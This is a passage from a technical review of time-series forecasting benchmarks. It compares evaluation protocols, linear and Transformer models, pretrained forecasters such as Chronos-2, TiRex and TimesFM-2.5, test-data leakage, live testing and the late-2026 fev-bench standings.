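| Look-back window | Best of 96, 336 and 512 steps (36 and 104 for short datasets) | Depends on the model | All earlier values, up to the model's limit | Depends on the model |
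| Test windows | Rolling, over the last fifth of the data | Non-overlapping, over the last tenth | Up to 20 per task | Non-overlapping, over a period set for each dataset |
| Tuning | Up to 8 configurations, best result kept | Search for trained networks, none for pretrained ones | Default settings for pretrained models, grid search for tree models | None |
| Seeds | No set number | No set number | No set number | No training; some models draw 100 random samples |
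| Summary | Errors by dataset, number of first places | Relative error, average rank | Win rate and relative error, with 95% intervals | Relative error, by task or by series |
| Who runs the models | The suite's designers | The designers, then model developers | The designers, then model developers | The suite's designers |

The dataset counts are not comparable. *GIFT-Eval* lists 23 datasets, but Shchur and colleagues count 55 in the same suite, apparently because they treat each sampling frequency as a separate dataset. By that rule, the ETT data count four times in fev-bench.

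The suites also choose horizons differently. In most of *GIFT-Eval*, the medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one. Shchur and colleagues use only one horizon per dataset, because results from the same dataset at several horizons are correlated. Qiao and colleagues set horizons by what a user would need, such as four hours, a day and a week when forecasting spaces in Singapore's car parks.

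None of the suites requires training models with several random seeds. Fev-bench partly makes up for this by retraining its neural networks before each test window, so a task's average can include up to 20 training runs.

Fev-bench summarises results in two ways. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against all the other models on all the tasks. With M models, it is average rank on another scale:

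win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the model's error relative to seasonal repetition. To compare two models, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate both measures, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. This treats the tasks as independent, but 15 of them come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data and several others are the same series at different frequencies, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The ranking barely changes when every domain or frequency gets equal weight.

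Even a well-documented protocol is easy to get wrong. In *TSFLab*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shared workbench of 323 models and 93 datasets for AI coding agents that do forecasting research. They asked agents to reproduce four recent papers that had no released code, with three attempts at each. When the agents had the full workbench, AI reviewers accepted all 12 attempts. When the agents lacked its written guide to protocols, the reviewers accepted only three, and all nine rejected attempts had used the wrong split boundaries for ETTh1. When the agents had the guide but wrote their own training and test code, the reviewers accepted five. The mistakes in that case included tuning on test scores and averaging the errors of batches of unequal size.

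A correct protocol did not guarantee results that matched the published ones either. With the full workbench, 73% of the reproduced errors were within 10% of the published values. The papers had left out settings such as the batch size or learning rate, so the agents had to guess them.

### Which data suit linear models and which suit Transformers

Qiu and colleagues concluded from TFB that linear models do better on data with a rising trend or large shifts, while Transformers do better on data with strong seasonality, stationarity (a stable mean and variance) or non-linear patterns. BasicTS+ made a similar distinction between datasets with clear, stable patterns and those with unclear or drifting ones.

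Part of the TFB analysis represents each trait by the dataset that scores highest on it. The table gives the MAE on five of these datasets, at T = 24 for the first two and T = 96 for the rest. Of the four models, only Crossformer relates the series to one another.

| Trait and dataset | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: FRED-MD (economic indicators) | 1.070 | **0.931** | 1.014 | 3.618 |
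| Shifts: NYSE (share prices) | 0.335 | **0.283** | 0.296 | 0.848 |
| Seasonality: Electricity | 0.237 | 0.236 | **0.233** | 0.237 |
| Stationarity: Solar | 0.287 | 0.254 | 0.273 | **0.230** |
| Correlated series: PEMS-BAY (road traffic) | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.361 | **0.326** |

On the first two datasets, NLinear beats PatchTST but DLinear does not. Both are linear, so the advantage probably comes from NLinear's subtraction of the last value rather than from linearity. On Electricity, all four models are within 2% of one another. On Solar, NLinear beats one Transformer and loses to the other. Qiu and colleagues also compare the best Transformer with the best linear model on each dataset, but they tested more Transformers, which gives the Transformers more chances to win.

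These results are too few and too mixed to support a rule for choosing a model from a dataset's traits. Brigato and colleagues later found that such traits did not predict whether PatchTST or DLinear would perform better.

TFB's full results favour PatchTST more clearly. Across 100 combinations of multivariate dataset and horizon, PatchTST has a lower MSE than DLinear in 80, NLinear in 75, and both in 59. These runs kept every test window and tried the same window lengths for every model. But Qiu and colleagues do not say whether they chose the best of the eight configurations by validation or test error.

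TFB also includes two older linear methods that most papers on neural forecasters leave out. Vector autoregression forecasts each series from the past values of all the series, and it has the lowest MAE on NASDAQ share prices at T = 24 (0.462, against 0.522 for NLinear). Ordinary linear regression has the lowest MAE on the Wind dataset at T = 96. But on the influenza dataset ILI at T = 24, linear regression's MAE is 4.856, against 0.835 for PatchTST, which suggests an unstable fit of the kind that ridge regression prevents.

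The same instability affects the 8,068 single series. Linear regression came first on 929 of them, more than any of the other 20 methods, while PatchTST came first on 381 and DLinear on 83. Yet the average MASE of linear regression is in the billions, because its forecasts diverged on some series. The comparison also disadvantages neural networks, because each model trained on one series at a time, with an input window only 1.25 times as long as the horizon, and many of the series have fewer than 300 values.

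### Why a pretrained forecaster is rarely linear

A pretrained forecaster has to predict unrelated series, such as shop sales, river levels and server loads, with one set of parameters. Zero-shot forecasting means using it on a new series without further training.

The task is much harder for a linear forecaster than forecasting one dataset. Suppose that some series repeat every 7 steps and others every 12. One linear rule can continue both kinds exactly:

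ŷ(t) = y(t−7) + y(t−12) − y(t−19)

For a series with a cycle of 7, the last two terms cancel, and for a cycle of 12, the first and last do. But if each value also contains independent noise with variance σ², this rule has an MSE of 4σ², while repeating the value from one cycle earlier has an MSE of 2σ². Each further cycle length that the rule must fit exactly doubles its MSE again. Least squares would produce a compromise that is less noisy but not exact for either kind of series.

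A Transformer computes its attention weights from the window, so it can learn to detect the cycle and use the right earlier value. A recurrent network can also adapt to the window through its internal state. This adaptability gives non-linear models an advantage in zero-shot forecasting, but the advantage disappears when a linear model can be fitted to a dataset whose series share the same cycles.

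Most leading pretrained forecasters are Transformers and are far larger than a linear model trained on one dataset. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and TimesFM-2.5 has 200 million, while DLinear usually has well under a million. TiRex is an exception to the use of Transformers. It is a recurrent network with 35 million parameters, built on xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM.

A user who runs no trials still relies on the developers' earlier tuning, as with published defaults. Developers can also compare several trained versions on a public suite and release the one with the best score. That would amount to choosing a configuration on the test split, even if the model had never trained on the suite's data.

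### Three meanings of a fair comparison

**Equal access to the target data.** Zero-shot forecasting may put a pretrained model at a disadvantage against a rival trained on the dataset, to a degree that depends on how much history the pretrained model can take as input. Hourly ETT data contain 17,420 readings, and fev-bench tests 20 windows of 168 hours. If these windows fill the end of the record, about 14,000 readings come before the first one. PatchTST can train on all of them, and TimesFM-2.5, which accepts 16,000 values, could take them all as input. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 values and TiRex only 2,048.

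Researchers can give both models equal access to the target dataset by adapting the pretrained model to its training split. In the HopFormer study described earlier, this adaptation lowered a pretrained Transformer's error on all four datasets. Alternatively, researchers can limit both models to a short history, which suits studies of forecasting for new shops or newly installed meters.

A comparison at **equal total computing** counts pretraining as well as use. If pretraining takes P hours, fitting a conventional model takes c hours per dataset, and zero-shot use takes almost no time, pretraining saves computing after P/c datasets. For example, if pretraining takes 10,000 hours and tuning and training a small Transformer takes 10, the saving starts after 1,000 datasets. If the conventional model is a ridge regression that takes one minute to fit, the saving starts after 600,000. A widely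 used model could easily be applied to more than 1,000 datasets, but a single research comparison would not include that many.

In a comparison based on **equal effort by the user**, each model runs as a user without special knowledge would run it. Fev-bench comes closest to this. Its median time for 100 series is 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and 664 seconds for PatchTST, including training. This gap overstates the difference between the models because the pretrained ones ran on a GPU and PatchTST ran on CPUs, but it is realistic for a user who has no time to tune a network.

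The right definition of a fair comparison depends on the claim. For someone choosing a finished forecasting model, the relevant standard is equal effort. A claim about architecture requires both models to have equal access to the target data and similar pretraining, and such comparisons are much rarer.

### Test data in the pretraining collection

Pretraining collections contain billions of public values, so they may include benchmark data. A model that has trained on the test period may partly reproduce memorized values instead of forecasting them. If it has trained only on the earlier part of the dataset, its forecasts are no longer zero-shot, but it has no unfair advantage over a model fitted to that part.

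Fev-bench requires developers to declare any overlap between their pretraining data and each task. They report the following:

| Pretrained model | Share of the 100 tasks with declared overlap |
|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 28% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10% |
| FlowState, Toto-1.0 | 8% each |
| TiRex, Sundial | 1% each |
| Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TabPFN-TS | 0% |

These declarations cover training on any part of a dataset, so they do not show that a model saw the test period or gained from it. But even a small gain could matter. If leakage lowered a model's error by 10% on ten of 100 tasks, its overall relative error would fall by

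1 − 0.9^0.1 ≈ 1%

On fev-bench's probabilistic measure, the relative errors of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 differ by only 0.7%.

For tasks with declared overlap, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained forecaster with no overlap. This removes any direct benefit from leakage and keeps all the models on the same 100 tasks. However, more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's results are therefore Chronos-Bolt's, so their similar win rates (67.4% and 67.0%) are partly an artefact of the substitution. When they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped every task with declared overlap for any other model, the order of the remaining models stayed the same.

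The rule does not require a developer to declare an overlap if the model trained on the same data at another frequency. A model could therefore train on the 15-minute ETT readings and count as zero-shot on the hourly ones, although both come from the same electricity transformers over the same two years.

*GIFT-Eval* offers developers a separate pretraining collection of 88 datasets and about 230 billion values that excludes its test data. Developers who use other collections have to disclose the contents. TIME instead relies on unfamiliar datasets, which lowers but does not remove the risk that a model saw the test data during pretraining. One of its datasets, hourly electricity prices in five markets, has been public since 2021 and is also in fev-bench. Developers can add the other datasets to future pretraining collections now that TIME has drawn attention to them.

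It is difficult for outsiders to check for overlap between training and test data. Qiao and colleagues point out that the same data circulate under different names and in different versions, and that a list of numbers gives few clues about its origin. Related series can also leak information, even if the datasets share no values. For example, a model trained on one region's electricity use during a heatwave has learned something about the neighbouring region's use that week.

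### Forecasting before the outcome exists

The surest safeguard is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Shchur and colleagues cite two live benchmarks of this kind from 2026, TS-Arena and Impermanent. The public leaderboard Shen and colleagues described in October 2026 also has live tracks, whose data include hourly electricity load in eight zones of the Texas grid and hourly temperature in 82 cities.

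Shen and colleagues report no live results. For their experiments, they exported the data up to 30 September 2026 and split them by date in the usual way. Those experiments test how well agents run a benchmark, so they do not show which forecaster does best on unseen outcomes.

Live testing is slow. A month of hourly data provides only one non-overlapping test window at T = 720, so ranking close competitors at that horizon could take years. Testing at shorter horizons and on many unrelated series would give an answer sooner. Shchur and colleagues regard live testing as a complement to fixed suites, because developers cannot wait months to find out whether a change helped.

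Another option is to keep the test data secret, as Kaggle competitions do. The organisers then have to limit the number of submissions, since entrants could otherwise tune on the returned scores. Entrants also cannot see which series their model forecasts badly.

### Standings in late 2026

An autumn 2026 revision of fev-bench ranks 21 models. The table lists ten of them, with their win rates and MASE relative to seasonal repetition (lower MASE is better).

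| Model | Type | Win rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained Transformer | 87.2% | 0.645 |
| TiRex | Pretrained recurrent network | 77.0% | 0.700 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained Transformer | 76.1% | 0.698 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained Transformer | 61.3% | 0.735 |
| CatBoost | Decision trees, trained on each task | 52.4% | 0.763 |
| TFT | Network with attention and recurrence, trained on each task | 45.7% | 0.795 |
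| PatchTST | Transformer, trained on each task | 41.3% | 0.816 |
| DeepAR | Recurrent network, trained on each task | 38.6% | 0.825 |
| AutoARIMA | Classical linear method, fitted to each series | 36.2% | 0.884 |
| Seasonal repetition | Nothing to fit | 20.0% | 1.000 |

Chronos-2 has a clear lead. In the pairwise comparisons, which use a measure of probabilistic accuracy, its advantage over every other model is statistically significant, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 cannot be separated. Several of fev-bench's designers also developed Chronos-2, so confirmation from another group is useful. TIME provides it, with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex as the top three of 12 pretrained models. (Two of TIME's designers work for Datadog, which developed a competing model, Toto.)

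The order below first place depends on how the results are combined. When Qiao and colleagues combined errors by series instead of by task, Moirai-2.0, TiRex and Toto usually took third to fifth place. Toto came third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones. Both suites tested TimesFM-2.5 and the first version of TiRex, so their rankings do not show how later versions would rank.

About half of Chronos-2's lead over TiRex comes from covariates, which TiRex cannot use. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, such as prices or weather, using them lowers Chronos-2's relative error from 0.591 to 0.530 on the probabilistic measure. Spread over all 100 tasks, that is a reduction of

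1 − (0.530 / 0.591)^0.42 ≈ 4.5%

Chronos-2's overall error on this measure is 8% below TiRex's. Without the covariates, its lead would be about 4%.

Neither ranking includes linear forecasters of the kind in the 2022 dispute. TIME includes no models trained on individual datasets, and fev-bench has no DLinear, NLinear or ridge regression. AutoARIMA is a poor substitute because Shchur and colleagues limited it to the latest 1,000 values and to seasons of at most 200 steps, which rules out the daily cycle in five-minute data (288 steps).

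The evidence for linear models against pretrained ones therefore comes from two 2025 results described earlier. Tuned linear regression beat Chronos Base on the *GIFT-Eval* data, and the principal-component baseline in *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* was competitive with leading pretrained forecasters. Both results suggest that pretraining may add little when a dataset has enough history to fit a linear model. They don't contradict fev-bench, where many series are short and the best model uses covariates, but they show that its ranking omits an important competitor.

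PatchTST's low position may also be partly due to limited tuning. Shchur and colleagues describe a grid search for the tree models but none for PatchTST. Their result shows how PatchTST performs for a user of a standard forecasting package, and a full search might improve it substantially.

### Architecture or training data

Four of the fev-bench results allow a rough separation of architecture from pretraining:

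| Relative error | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each task | 0.816 (PatchTST) | 0.825 (DeepAR) |
| Pretrained | 0.698 (TimesFM-2.5) | 0.700 (TiRex) |

Changing the architecture changes the error by about 1% or less, while moving from a model trained on each task to a pretrained one lowers it by about 15%. The success of pretrained Transformers is weak evidence that attention improves forecasts, because a pretrained model without attention does equally well.

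The 15% cannot be attributed to more training data alone, because the pretrained models are also newer, used far more computing for training, and their developers had already tuned them. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 also differ in size and training data, so a better architecture in one could offset better data in the other.

Size alone does not explain the progress. In TIME, the latest version of each of three model families beats its predecessor with fewer parameters:

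| Family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 500 million (2.0) | 200 million (2.5) |
| Chronos | 205 million (Bolt) | 120 million (Chronos-2) |
| Moirai | 91 million (first version) | 11 million (2.0) |

The gains must come from better data, better training or better design, but developers usually change several of these at once. Moirai's developers, for example, changed both the type of Transformer and the form of its forecasts. There is some evidence that the choice of data matters. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* reports that varied pretraining data were more effective than large amounts from a few sources. It also reports that both attention and the final linear layer mattered for accuracy on unfamiliar data.

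A direct test would pretrain a Transformer, a recurrent network and a simpler non-linear network of similar size on the same collection, with the same number of tuning trials for each. *GIFT-Eval*'s pretraining collection would suit this because it excludes the suite's test data. The comparison should also include ridge regression fitted to each target dataset, to show where a pretrained model is worth using.
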